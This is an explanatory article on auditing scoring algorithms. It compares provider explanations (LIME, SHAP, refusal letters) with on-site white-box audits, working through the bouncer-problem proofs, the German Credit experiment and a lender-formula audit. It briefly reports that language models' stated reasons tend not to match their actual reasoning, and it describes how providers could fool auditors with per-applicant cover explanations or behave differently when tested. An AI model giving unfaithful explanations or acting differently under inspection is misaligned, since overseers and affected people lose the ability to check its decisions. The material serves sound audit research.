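# On-site white-box audits of algorithms compared with trusting the provider's explanations

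## What provider explanations and on-site audits are

Banks, employers and online platforms use algorithms to score, rank and refuse people. The provider is the organisation that runs such an algorithm and answers for its decisions. A provider explanation is any reason for a decision that comes from the provider or its system. The alternative to trusting that explanation is an on-site white-box audit, in which an outside examiner inspects the model itself on the provider's premises or equipment.

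The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes sample letters for lenders to send to applicants they turn down. In the CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022), the lender tells the applicant that a scoring system gives points to items in the application, based on the repayment histories of many earlier customers, and that her application "did not score a sufficient number of points". That may well be true, but she cannot tell from the letter whether any further reasons the lender adds are the ones that led to the refusal, or whether the system also counted something the lender would rather not admit. To check, somebody would have to see either the scoring system or the results of a great many other applicants.

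### Kinds of provider explanation

The refusal letter is the simplest kind of provider explanation. On Fannie Mae's *Adverse Action Form*, a template from the US mortgage company, the lender ticks boxes for reasons such as income below the minimum, employment too short, or too few credit references. The samples in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* include a section for the principal reasons, which lenders must complete in every case. A checklist suits a scorecard with a dozen inputs better than a complex model, because the input that counted most in the model may have no box. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) addresses lenders who use AI models and refuse people for reasons that the sample checklist does not accurately describe.

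Online platforms offer notices on request, such as the one behind Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" button. Facebook's advertising system has used up to 893 features of a user, according to research cited in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020). A notice of a few lines has to leave out most of these features.

A provider can also compute which inputs most influenced a single decision and hand over the ranking. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one method for doing this. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and counts the copies closest to the original most heavily. It then fits a surrogate model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that imitates the complicated model on similar cases. The surrogate's weights are the explanation.

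*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the gap between a model's average output and its output for one applicant among her features. The order in which features enter the calculation affects how much each seems to contribute, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Suppose the average score is 60 and hers is 40. If income enters first, the expected score falls to 50, and her short employment then lowers it to 40. If employment enters first, the score falls to 55, and income then lowers it to 40. Income accounts for 10 points in one order and 15 in the other, so SHAP assigns it 12.5 points and employment 7.5. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one division of this additive form meets three conditions, one of which is that the shares add up to the whole gap. In practice the software approximates the values, often by assuming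 that features vary independently, which income and employment hardly do. The theorem also holds for any model the provider feeds into the tool, so it doesn't establish that this model is the one that refused the loan.

When a language model makes or advises on a decision, it can generate reasons in ordinary prose, either before its answer or afterwards, on request. Sarkar (2024) proposed calling such accounts "exoplanations", to stress that they originate outside the process they purport to explain. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, wrote that language models' justifications tend not to match their actual reasoning. Both judgements concern the models of that time. Unlike reasoning given afterwards, reasoning given before the answer can shape the decision, because a model's later words depend on its earlier ones.

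### What explanations offer

Provider explanations have merits that an audit cannot replace. They take little computation. In 2016, LIME needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees, though it needed about ten minutes for an image-recognition network. Explanations can reach every person affected by a decision, whereas an auditor examines a system and a sample of its cases. They can also tell someone what to change. In Le Merrer and Trédan's analogy, a nightclub bouncer turns a guest away and gives the reason, so the guest can come back in different shoes. An interviewee in I'MTech's *Shedding some light on black box algorithms* distinguishes an individual's need to understand and challenge a decision from a regulator's or court's need to understand how the algorithm works, overall and in a particular case. Explanations in letters and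 notices mainly serve the individual's need.

The same tools also help people who already have the model. Ribeiro and colleagues studied a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which is unrelated to either subject but appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them from the atheism group. Developers in that position want to know the truth and can run the tool as often as they like, whereas the loan applicant receives a single output from a tool controlled by a party that may prefer a different answer.

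### Levels of access

How much an outsider can verify depends on what the provider lets them see, and Casper and colleagues sort that access into levels. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probability the model gives each possible output. With white-box access, the auditor can run the model and examine its internals, including its weights (the numbers set by training), the values it computes for each case, and its gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in an input or a weight. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). Outside-the-box access covers resources beyond the model itself: source code, training data, documents, logs, internal test results, and the staff who can explain them.

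In condensed form, Casper and colleagues match checks to levels as follows:

| Check | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running test cases and hand-made attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Searching for failures with output probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Searching for failures with gradients | No | No | Yes | No |
| Studying internal values and mechanisms | No | No | Yes | No |
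| Fine-tuning to expose hidden abilities | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewing source code, training data and methods | No | No | No | Yes |

Outside-the-box access therefore differs from white-box access in kind, not degree. An auditor with only documents and code listings cannot run the system on any case, while the weights alone don't show which data the provider trained them on. The division also fits neural networks better than older decision software. In a benefits calculator that programmers wrote by hand, the source code is the decision procedure, so an auditor who reads it already has white-box access.

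Black-box access is enough to prove some violations. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) point out in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* that an auditor can establish a violation by finding one input whose output breaks a precisely stated rule. Showing that a system complies is harder. If a few hundred queries reveal no violations, the auditor has a statistical guarantee only that violations are uncommon among inputs of the kind they tried, and the possible inputs usually outnumber the queries by many orders of magnitude.

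White-box access offers a different kind of evidence from queries. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries, the auditor can only collect examples of the chatbot behaving well or badly. But if a classifier trained on the model's internal values cannot distinguish users who claim to be conservative from those who claim to be liberal, the auditor has stronger grounds for thinking that the chatbot does not adapt to the difference. A weak classifier may miss information that is there, however, and Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.

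When Google lobbied on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, it argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is partly persuasive for neural networks, because their source code reveals little about behaviour encoded in the weights, but that is a reason to show auditors the weights as well. The claim is less persuasive when auditors need to find out why the system refused a particular person rather than how often it errs.

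### "On-site" and "white-box"

"On-site" describes where an audit takes place and "white-box" describes what the auditor can see, so an audit can be one without the other. An inspector may spend a week in a provider's offices with some documents and a terminal that accepts queries, but never see the model itself. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has white-box access at home.

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) expect "stiff resistance" from providers to any requirement to publish models that are valuable intellectual property. On-site audits are one way to address that objection, because the code and weights can stay on the provider's premises. Casper and colleagues compare the use of secure rooms at a developer's site with the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 experts from about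 80 countries to nuclear facilities.

The other proposal is remote access, called de facto white-box access, in which auditors run any analysis they choose through an interface but cannot copy the weights. In one version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. The secure room gives auditors more freedom but requires travel and supervision. The interface is more convenient but hard to build safely, because even the products of weights and internal values, which look harmless, may let an outsider reconstruct the model.

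### Where the proposal came from

The case for inspecting explanations on site grew out of doubts about checking them remotely. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) argued that a provider can always hide the real reason for a single decision behind an acceptable one, as a bouncer can blame a guest's shoes. They suggested two remedies. The first was a cryptographic protocol that might bind a provider to its explanations, similar to those that let cloud companies prove to a customer that they still hold a file or have carried out a computation. They knew of no existing protocol that did this for explanations. The second was for users to pool their observations, as an earlier team had done with 43 Uber accounts to study surge pricing.

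The version published in 2020 kept both remedies and discussed the drawbacks of pooling more openly. Loan applicants would have to disclose their savings and employment status to one another. Le Merrer and Trédan estimated that if applicants did not coordinate their queries, they would need on the order of |X| log |X| queries to cover a system with |X| possible inputs, more than the number of inputs.

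Neither remedy requires anyone to enter the provider's premises. In a November 2019 interview, however, the two researchers told the organisation AlgorithmWatch that explanations should be checked at least partly on-premises (Kayser-Bril, 2019, *“Explainable AI” doesn’t work for online services*). They compared this with restaurant hygiene inspections. Inspectors cannot judge a kitchen from the dishes it serves, so they go in, measure the fridge temperature and look for rodents. The researchers also recalled the Dieselgate scandal, in which Volkswagen and other carmakers programmed cars to behave differently during pollution tests, and warned that an explanation algorithm could likewise change its answers depending on who is asking.

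The kitchen comparison supports inspecting on site, but the carmakers deceived examiners who had the actual vehicle, so physical access alone would not have exposed the fraud. Aleksandra Sowa, an IT compliance expert whom Kayser-Bril also consulted, focused on the inspectors. She wanted an independent authority with the resources to investigate and punish, staffed by auditors who have legal and technical expertise and can interpret what they find. These were opinions in a news article, and nobody in it specified what an inspector of algorithms should measure.

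Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied mathematically whether a group of users, or a third party acting for them, could pool decisions and explanations and at least check that these were consistent. With many features, each explanation typically covers such a small region of possible cases that almost no other pooled case falls inside it, which leaves almost nothing to compare. They concluded that the check would require an auditor with more access to the model, perhaps to its full specification or even its training data. They wrote that such access "could potentially" remove the obstacle, and left the precise kind to future research. They proved that outside data can be insufficient, but not that an inspection would succeed.

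### What the evidence has to settle

How far an applicant, a regulator or a court should rely on each approach depends on three questions. The first is whether the explanation names what actually produced the decision. An explanation can fail this test by being false, or by being accurate but omitting the feature that mattered. The second is whether inspection reveals enough beyond what an outsider could learn from queries to justify its cost and the risk to trade secrets. Only experiments and actual cases can answer this, because the levels of access describe what an auditor can try, not what auditors find. The third is whether the inspected system is the one in use. A provider willing to invent a reason for an applicant might also be willing to prepare a different model for the inspector.

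## What has been proved about explanations checked from outside

Le Merrer and Trédan formalized their nightclub bouncer analogy mathematically and proved what an outsider with black-box access can and cannot detect. Their short proofs concern a provider that wants to deceive. Researchers studying local explanations later found related limits even when the provider is honest.

### The provider and the applicant

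The model has a classifier C, which takes a person's features and returns one of two decisions, such as "enter" or "bounce". Le Merrer and Trédan divide the features into permitted and forbidden ones. A feature is forbidden if the provider does not want to admit using it. The law may prohibit its use, or the provider may want to protect a business secret, avoid bad press or stop customers from gaming the score. A classifier is permitted if changing only the forbidden features never changes the decision. Any other classifier is called discriminating, so the term also covers a lender that lawfully uses a feature but hides it as a trade secret.

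The definition covers only direct use. If a lender ignores ethnicity but relies on postcode, a proxy for ethnicity, its classifier counts as permitted if postcode is on the permitted list, however unequal the results.

The applicant submits her features and receives a decision with a reason. Le Merrer and Trédan set a strict standard for the reason, which must be a rule of the form "if a, then b", where a describes the applicant and b is the decision. She can check that a is true of her and that she received b, but not that everyone who fits a gets b. Similarly, a guest turned away from a club for his white shoes can confirm that he is wearing them, but he can't tell from his own refusal whether the club turns away everyone in white shoes. The strict standard strengthens the negative results, because a provider that may give vague or partial reasons has even more room to mislead.

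### The public relations attack

The deception works because the applicant cannot check whether the explanation describes the model that made the decision. The provider decides with its real classifier C. It then builds a surrogate model that uses only permitted features and reaches the same decision in this one case, and sends the applicant an explanation of the surrogate. Le Merrer and Trédan call this the public relations attack.

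In their example, age is the forbidden feature, and a club's real rule is a small decision tree that first checks whether the guest is in disguise. The club admits disguised guests under 60 and refuses older ones. For guests without a disguise, the decision depends on whether they wear pink socks.

Suppose a club refuses a disguised man of 62. The true reason is that it does not admit disguised people aged 60 or over. To hide the age test, the provider copies its decision tree, deletes the question about age, and connects the question about disguise directly to the outcome this guest reached. This surrogate refuses every disguised guest, so the provider tells the man that the club does not admit disguised people. He is in disguise and the club refused him, so both of his checks succeed.

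The next guest is a disguised woman of 49, who gets in under the real tree. The provider repeats the procedure but connects disguise to "enter", and tells her that the club allows disguised people. Each explanation is accurate for its own surrogate, and neither mentions age. The two explanations contradict each other, but each guest hears only one.

The attack takes little computation for decision trees, since the provider only prunes a tree it already has. It works less well for a club that admits men, refuses women and considers nothing else. With sex removed from the explanation, the club can only claim to admit everyone or no one, and few guests would believe either.

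The attack is so hard to detect because the provider can build a new surrogate for each person. In fairwashing experiments, which try to make an unfair system look fair, researchers have instead fitted one surrogate to many decisions and accepted that it would not match them all. Any mismatch an outsider noticed would expose the manipulation. A provider that had to explain one fixed model to everyone would lose most of its freedom. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a statement cryptographically without revealing the data behind it, are one possible way to enforce this requirement.

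### Why a single explanation cannot expose the deception

Suppose a provider refuses Anna and gives her a reason. A rule that refuses anyone with exactly Anna's permitted features and admits everyone else would also refuse her, and it is permitted because it uses no forbidden feature. So there is always at least one permitted classifier that fits her refusal. An honest provider running that classifier would send her the same decision and reason as a dishonest provider pretending to run it, so Anna cannot tell the two apart by any test of what she receives.

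A rule aimed at one person would produce an absurd reason ("because it is specifically you"). Le Merrer and Trédan use such a rule only to show that a cover story always exists, and the pruned trees show that the story can also sound ordinary.

They then count how many permitted classifiers could be used to explain Anna's refusal. The permitted classifiers can be split into pairs of opposites, where one admits everyone the other refuses and refuses everyone the other admits. Exactly one classifier in each pair refuses Anna, so exactly half of all permitted classifiers agree with her refusal. With two yes-or-no permitted features, for example, there are four possible profiles and 16 permitted classifiers, eight of which refuse her. Many of the classifiers counted are too strange to explain to anyone, so one half is not the probability of finding a believable excuse.

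Each decision an outsider sees about someone with a new permitted profile halves the number of classifiers that agree with all the decisions seen so far. In the small example, one of the 16 classifiers still remains after the outsider has seen a decision for each of the four profiles. The number falls to zero only if two people with the same permitted profile receive different decisions.

### Incoherent pairs

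Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an incoherent pair if they are alike in every permitted feature but receive different decisions. The disguised guests aged 49 and 62 form such a pair if both wear white socks.

A classifier has an incoherent pair if and only if it discriminates. An incoherent pair in a permitted classifier would mean that a difference in forbidden features alone had changed the decision, which the definition of a permitted classifier rules out. Conversely, a classifier with no incoherent pair gives the same decision to everyone with the same permitted features, whatever their forbidden features, so it is permitted. An outsider who could test every possible input would therefore always catch a discriminating provider.

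These arguments mostly follow from the definition, and they prove slightly less than Le Merrer and Trédan claim. Their paper describes an incoherent pair as proof of a public relations attack, but a club that says openly that it uses age also has incoherent pairs. The pair proves that a forbidden feature affected a decision, and it shows deception only if the explanation left that feature out.

Testing every input is rarely possible. Twenty-four yes-or-no features allow about 16.8 million inputs, and features such as income take many more than two values. As with any black-box test, a partial search that finds no problem does not clear the provider.

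An auditor can search for incoherent pairs using decisions alone, but explanations can sometimes make it easier to show that a provider is lying. If the club claims to refuse everyone in disguise, admitting any disguised guest disproves the claim, regardless of the guest's other features. This works only where the possible decisions are mutually exclusive. A service's reason for recommending one film, for example, doesn't commit it to any decision about other films.

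### The German Credit experiment

To see how often incoherent pairs occur in practice, Le Merrer and Trédan used the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features and labels each a good or bad risk. They trained 30 small neural networks, each with a single hidden layer of 23 neurons, to an average accuracy of about 77%. They treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex/status, age, and whether the customer was a foreigner. The networks were trained on all the features and were not designed to discriminate or deceive, so the experiment measures how often the four forbidden features change an ordinary model's credit decision.

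The researchers took 50 customers whom the networks had not seen in training and gave each one the forbidden features of the other 49, which produced 2,450 altered profiles. Whenever a network's decision changed, the original and the altered profile formed an incoherent pair. Swapping all four forbidden features changed 4.25% of decisions on average, and swapping only one changed between 0.27% and 2.27%. In a cruder test, they set one forbidden feature to a random value from its range, and 8.09% of decisions changed. These profiles look artificial, however, so a provider might recognise them as tests.

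If each pair has a probability p of being incoherent, and the pairs are independent, the chance that none of n pairs is incoherent is (1 − p)^n. An outsider who wants that chance to be no more than 1% needs n = ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p) pairs. For p = 4.25%, the formula gives 107 pairs after rounding up, but Le Merrer and Trédan report 160 for 99% confidence. Their figure matches 99.9% confidence instead. With 0.001 in place of 0.01, the formula reproduces all five of their counts, although the paper attaches two of them to the wrong features.

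| Feature swapped | Decisions changed | Pairs reported for 99% | Formula at 99% | Formula at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 246 | 368 |
| Sex/status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 | 490 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 301 | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | 107 | 160 |

The published counts thus correspond to 99.9% confidence, and those for employment and age appear to be swapped. The description of the code covers the percentages but not the pair counts, so it does not show how the error arose.

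The correction makes detection somewhat easier than the paper suggests. An organisation that can submit test profiles freely could test 107 pairs, and if 4.25% of pairs are incoherent, it would need only about 24 on average to find the first. A person applying for one loan cannot do this, and a provider can limit the number of queries or block anyone who sends too many.

A more serious difficulty is that the outsider doesn't know p. Finding nothing in 107 pairs is good evidence against a rate of 4.25% or more, but not against rarer discrimination. If one pair in 10,000 is incoherent, it takes about 46,000 pairs to have a 99% chance of finding one. The rate also varied between networks, with a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points when all four features changed. Le Merrer's *The bouncer problem (code for experiments)* gives an example run with a rate of 2.6%, which would require 174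 pairs. The pairs also aren't really independent, because many different swaps may change the decision for a borderline customer, while none change it for a customer with excellent credit.

The widely used version of the dataset "suffers from severe errors in the coding information", according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* page. The percentages still measure how often swapping those columns changed a decision, but they are weak evidence about how age or nationality affects real lending.

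Le Merrer and Trédan also relate the chance of finding an incoherent pair to the strength of the discrimination. Suppose a lender accepts a share B of profiles when they carry the favoured value of a forbidden feature and a smaller share αB when they carry the other value, and that no profile does worse with the favoured value. The decision then changes for a share B(1 − α) of the profiles. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80 percent rule, an α below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination. If α is exactly 0.8 and the lender accepts half of the favoured profiles, one pair in ten is incoherent, and testing 44 pairs gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the lender accepts only 5% of the favoured profiles, one pair in a hundred is incoherent, and the number needed rises to 459. Outside testing can therefore expose heavy, direct discrimination quite quickly, but it is much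 slower where few people are accepted.

### Checking explanations against pooled decisions

An auditor can use incoherent pairs to detect whether a provider uses forbidden features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied a more general pooled check, which tests whether the explanations match the model. In their setting, the auditor cannot choose the inputs and works from a random sample of cases.

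They define a local explanation as a region around a case together with a simple classifier that is supposed to imitate the model inside that region. In the explanation "we refuse applicants who earn under €2,000 a month and have spent less than a year in their job", the region contains everyone who meets both conditions, and the simple classifier refuses them all. Anchors, a tool that searches for such rules, produces explanations in exactly this form. For LIME and gradient-based methods, the region is roughly a small ball around the case and the classifier is linear. SHAP does not fit the definition, because its values come with neither a region nor a classifier.

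The local loss of an explanation is the share of cases in its region on which the simple classifier and the model disagree. If the lender accepts 10 of the 200 applicants who meet both conditions, the local loss is 5%. The auditor sets a threshold γ at which local loss becomes unacceptable, and the explainability loss is the share of all cases whose explanation has a local loss of γ or more. If γ is 10%, the lender's rule passes. At that threshold, an explainability loss of 30% would mean that three in ten applicants received an explanation that is wrong for at least a tenth of the people it covers.

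The smaller the regions, the more data the auditor needs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the share of the population in the smallest region the locality, λ. To judge an explanation, the auditor needs other cases from the region it covers, and a sample of n cases contains on average only nλ from the smallest region.

An auditor cannot always make up for this by combining thin evidence from many regions. In a simplified example, a patchy provider's explanations are always right in half of the regions and wrong 20% of the time in the other half, while a uniform provider's explanations are wrong 10% of the time everywhere. If the auditor sees one case per region, a tenth of the cases contradict their explanations under either provider. Yet with γ at 15%, the explainability loss is 50% for the patchy provider and zero for the uniform one. The auditor can begin to tell them apart only by observing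 repeated cases from the same region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's proof uses subtler alternatives that remain indistinguishable until some region has supplied many cases, and the number required grows as the auditor demands more precision.

Their lower bound allows for a small error ε (the larger of two tolerances, one on the threshold and one on the estimate). For any auditing method there is some classifier, with explanations as simple as the lender's rule, for which the method gives an inaccurate answer at least a third of the time if the number of cases is no more than

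c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε)).

The proof gives c₀ = 1/2592 and c₁ = 8. When ε is 0.01, about 12,800 cases are not enough for a region that contains one person in a million, and about 7.4 million are not enough for a region that contains one in a billion. These are worst-case figures, which the proof derives from models that behave like a random patchwork. A smooth scoring model may be easier to audit.

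The upper bound comes from a simple method in which the auditor splits the sample in two and tests the explanations in one part against the decisions in the other. Apart from logarithmic factors, the method needs on the order of 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) cases, where ε₁ is the tolerance on the threshold and ε₂ the tolerance on the estimate. Large regions therefore make an audit possible, but it may still need many cases. If the smallest region holds 1% of the population and both γ and ε₁ are 10%, the last term alone is a million. Together, the two bounds show that for small tolerances the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

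Regions shrink quickly as conditions are added. If an explanation restricts each of 24 independent features to half of the population, its region contains about one person in 17 million. If it restricts only three of them, its region contains one in eight, even though the model uses just as many features.

Linear explanations can do far worse. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example with data on three concentric spheres, where the inner and outer spheres get one decision and the middle sphere gets the opposite. A flat boundary can follow a curved surface only over a tiny area. They proved that any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 24 features, that limit is about one case in 94 billion. If users pooled a million cases, the chance that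 any of them fell in a given region of that size would still be only about one in 94,000.

The spheres are a mathematical construction, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg did not measure the regions of a real credit model. For images, they argued from published examples that the regions must be extremely small. They concluded that groups of users are "never in a position to *guarantee* trust" in a model. This conclusion is well supported where models have many features and explanations are narrow, but it is too sweeping for a lender that gives short, broad rules. They acknowledge that Anchors can produce auditable explanations for tables with few features. Even a successful audit would not show that the provider is trustworthy, because an explanation can match the model throughout its region and still mislead in some other way.

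### Hidden features and better searches

Incoherent pairs are conclusive only if the outsider knows every feature the provider uses. Two applicants who look identical on paper may differ in something the lender records without telling them, such as how often they have opened its app. The lender can then attribute the different decisions to that feature. An outsider may also fail to test the feature that matters because nobody suspects it. Le Merrer and Trédan acknowledge that providers are unlikely to publish a complete list. The classifier must also stay the same between queries, because an update between two applications could produce what looks like an incoherent pair.

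The experiment's random swaps, however, make detection look harder than it needs to be. Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100 on permitted features, secretly adds 5 points for anyone under 60, and accepts totals of 50 or more. If scores are spread evenly, changing a random applicant's age alters the decision only when the permitted score is between 45 and 50, which is 5% of the time. Random testing then takes 90 pairs to find such a case with 99% confidence. A tester who can vary income freely can find an incoherent pair in eight queries. She starts with two profiles aged over 60, one refused and one accepted, and repeatedly tries the income halfway between them. After seven queries she is within a point of the cut-off. She then lowers the age on the refused profile to below 60, and the lender accepts it. This method works only with a smooth score and the freedom to submit invented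 profiles, so it is little use to real applicants or against a very irregular model.

Explanations can speed up the search further if they are honest. *XAudit* (Yadav, 2022) studied auditors who test whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature and receive an explanation with each answer. Counterfactual explanations, which present a similar case with the other outcome, were extremely helpful for linear classifiers. The nearest case on the other side of a flat boundary lies at a right angle to it, so the change in each feature is proportional to that feature's weight. If the nearest accepted applicant differs from a rejected one in age, the model uses age. Yadav also found that typical rules from Anchors reduced the number of queries well below the worst case. For decision trees, the average number of queries was considerably lower than the number of nodes in the tree. But a provider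 carrying out a public relations attack would compute the counterfactual from its surrogate, in which age has no weight, and the auditor would have to rely on the decisions alone.

### Honest explanations

None of these results shows that any particular explanation is false. The impossibility proof shows that an applicant cannot tell an honest explanation from a dishonest one, so a letter that mentions only permitted features gives her no reason to trust the provider more or less. Even a dishonest provider's explanation can be accurate. For example, the club never considers the age of a guest without a disguise, so his socks do determine whether he gets in. In the German Credit experiment, swapping all four forbidden features left about 96% of decisions unchanged, and for many of those customers an explanation based on permitted features could have been correct.

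Even honest explanations can be uninformative. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) assumed that a provider computes its explanations exactly and reports them truthfully. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions on other cases that the original decision alone does not rule out. For decision trees of unlimited depth, they proved that SHAP values are not informative in this sense.

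The proof uses the fact that an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that exactly match hers on at least one feature. If features vary continuously, other applicants almost never match her exactly on any of them. A deep enough tree can therefore put each of them in a tiny region of its own, give each any output, and still produce the same SHAP values for her. Günther and colleagues proved similar results for gradients, for rules with exceptions, and for counterfactuals that are not guaranteed to be the closest. These results hold for any finite number of explanations.

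Some explanations avoid this problem. A rule without exceptions determines the decision for everyone it covers. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the closest shows that nobody nearer to the applicant received the other decision, but practical tools search by trial and error and cannot guarantee this. The standard is also demanding because it counts only what a recipient can rule out with certainty. Someone who thinks most credit models are fairly smooth might still reasonably infer something from SHAP values, but Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future work. They have not extended their results from tabular data to text or language models.

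SHAP values become informative when the recipient knows that the model is simple, such as a tree with a limited number of levels. An applicant usually has to trust the provider about that, but an auditor who has the tree can count the levels.

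## How an auditor with the code and weights checks a decision

An auditor who has the model does not need to infer its rule from a few answers. They can run it on the applicant's own case, change one input at a time and see what moves the result. Suppose a lender uses this formula:

score = 2 × income + years in job − 3 × postcode flag

Income is in tens of thousands of dollars. The flag is 1 for addresses in districts that the lender considers risky and 0 for all others. The lender accepts anyone who scores 8 or more. One applicant earns $35,000, has been in her job for two years and lives in a flagged district, so she scores 7 + 2 − 3 = 6. The lender refuses her and writes that she has not been in her job long enough, without mentioning her postcode.

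### Checking one refusal step by step

The auditor first settles which claim to test. The lender might mean that more time in the job would have changed the outcome, that employment counted against the applicant more than any other factor, or that only the factors in the letter affected the decision. The auditor can confirm the first claim with a single test, but must check every other input to confirm the last. A claim about the whole system, such as "we never use postcodes", also covers future applicants, so the auditor can't prove it from one file, although one file could be enough to disprove it.

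Next, the lender sets aside a fixed copy of everything that produced the decision. The copy must include the code, any weights, the acceptance threshold, the table of flagged postcodes and the exact versions of supporting software. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that a new version of a shared software library can radically change how a program behaves. Some programs also start their random number generator from the clock, so nobody can reproduce their output without knowing the time of the run. Systems that learn from every new case are harder to freeze, because the model that refused the applicant is soon lost unless the lender saved it. The auditor must check separately that the lender uses the same model on the public.

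The auditor then feeds in the logged inputs and checks that the score comes out as 6. If it doesn't, the version, the log or the auditor's understanding of the system is wrong, and the auditor would risk explaining a decision that the lender may never have made. Neural networks need a small tolerance because different hardware and software round numbers differently. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers re-ran networks to check the answers of competing tools, allowing a tolerance of 0.0001 in the outputs even with fixed software versions. A score within 0.0001 of the threshold could fall on either side of it.

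Even an exact match leaves some doubt about the log. Kroll and colleagues note that logs are ordinary files, which someone with access can rewrite to record events that never happened. The auditor can compare the log with documents the lender does not control, such as the applicant's own copies of her application and refusal letter.

The auditor also needs to check where each input came from and how it was processed. The $35,000 may come from the application form or from a data broker, and the two years may be 35 months rounded down. The flag depends on an address and on a table compiled from older data. If the applicant has moved and the lender used her previous address, her correct score may be 9, and she should have got the loan. The formula would still have worked as designed, so reading it would not reveal the mistake.

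With the inputs confirmed, the auditor changes them one at a time and runs the model again.

| Change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Refused |
| Four years in the job instead of two | 8 | Accepted |
| Income of $45,000 instead of $35,000 | 8 | Accepted |
| No postcode flag | 9 | Accepted |

The lender told the truth about employment, since two more years of employment would have got her the loan. But removing the flag also reverses the decision, and by a wider margin. If postcode is a forbidden feature, the applicant forms an incoherent pair with a neighbour who has the same income and employment but lives just outside the district.

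The auditor can also tell from the formula who else the flag affects. An applicant needs 8 points from income and employment without the flag, and 11 with it. The flag therefore changes the outcome for every flagged applicant with at least 8 but fewer than 11 points from those inputs, and for nobody else. The auditor can count these people in the lender's records, whereas an outsider would have to find that range by trial and error.

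Whether employment was her main problem depends on whom the auditor compares her with. Suppose the average applicant earns $40,000 and has five years in the job, and one applicant in five has a flag. The average score is then 12.4, which is 6.4 points above hers. Employment accounts for 3 points of the gap, the flag for 2.4 and income for 1. Now suppose the auditor compares her with people who only just got a loan, who average $35,000 and three years in the job, and 30% of whom have a flag. Employment then accounts for 1 point of the gap and the flag for 2.1. A lender could honestly use the first group and rank employment first, but a lender that wanted to keep postcodes out of its letters could choose the first group to get the same ranking. It would help the auditor to know which group the lender used and when it made that choice.

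The auditor compares these results with the letter and finds that short employment was one reason for the refusal and that the flag was another, which the lender left out of the letter. Setting the flag to zero shows only how this formula would have treated the applicant without it. If the lender had built the formula without postcodes, the weights on income and employment would probably have been different.

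### Rules, trees and coefficients

In handwritten software, the auditor can look for where the program branches on an input. Kroll and colleagues explain how reading and running the program complement each other. If the code treats everyone with less than a year in the job the same way, the auditor can test one such person and infer the result for the rest. Someone without the code could test a hundred of them and still not know how the program would treat the next one.

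Even experts can miss serious flaws when they read code. Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed much of the internet's encrypted traffic, went unnoticed for two years in code anyone could inspect, and the best commercial tools for finding that class of error missed it. Heartbleed was an accident, and programmers who hide a flaw deliberately can make it harder to find. Kroll and colleagues mention an annual contest for code that misbehaves yet passes visual inspection.

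A decision tree is easier to check. The auditor follows the applicant's answers from the top of the tree to the outcome and lists the questions along the way. The nightclub that hid its age rule from each guest could not hide it from an auditor who held its tree, because the question about age is on the path. Still, a question on the path may not have affected the outcome. If a tree asks about postcode and then refuses everyone with under three years in the job on both branches, the postcode made no difference to an applicant with two years. The auditor can check this by changing the answer and following the other branch. This works well for one tree but not for a model that combines the votes of a thousand trees, where the auditor has to rely mainly on running cases through the model.

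In a weighted sum such as the lender's formula, the coefficients show how much of one input offsets another. For every applicant, a flag lowers the score by as much as three years in the job or $15,000 of income raises it. The raw coefficients can mislead because they depend on units. If the lender measured income in dollars, its coefficient would be 0.0002, and income would look negligible beside the flag although the scores would be the same. A coefficient of zero does show that the model makes no direct use of an input, which an applicant could not learn from any number of letters.

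### Looking inside a neural network

Reading a neural network's weights doesn't reveal its rule. The auditor can still re-run a refusal, trace the inputs and remove the flag, and for one applicant they learn as much as they did with the formula. But they no longer have a simple way to identify everyone the flag affects. Networks that process text are even harder to check, because they may have no separate input for postcode. A language model that reads a cover letter could infer the district from the name of a school.

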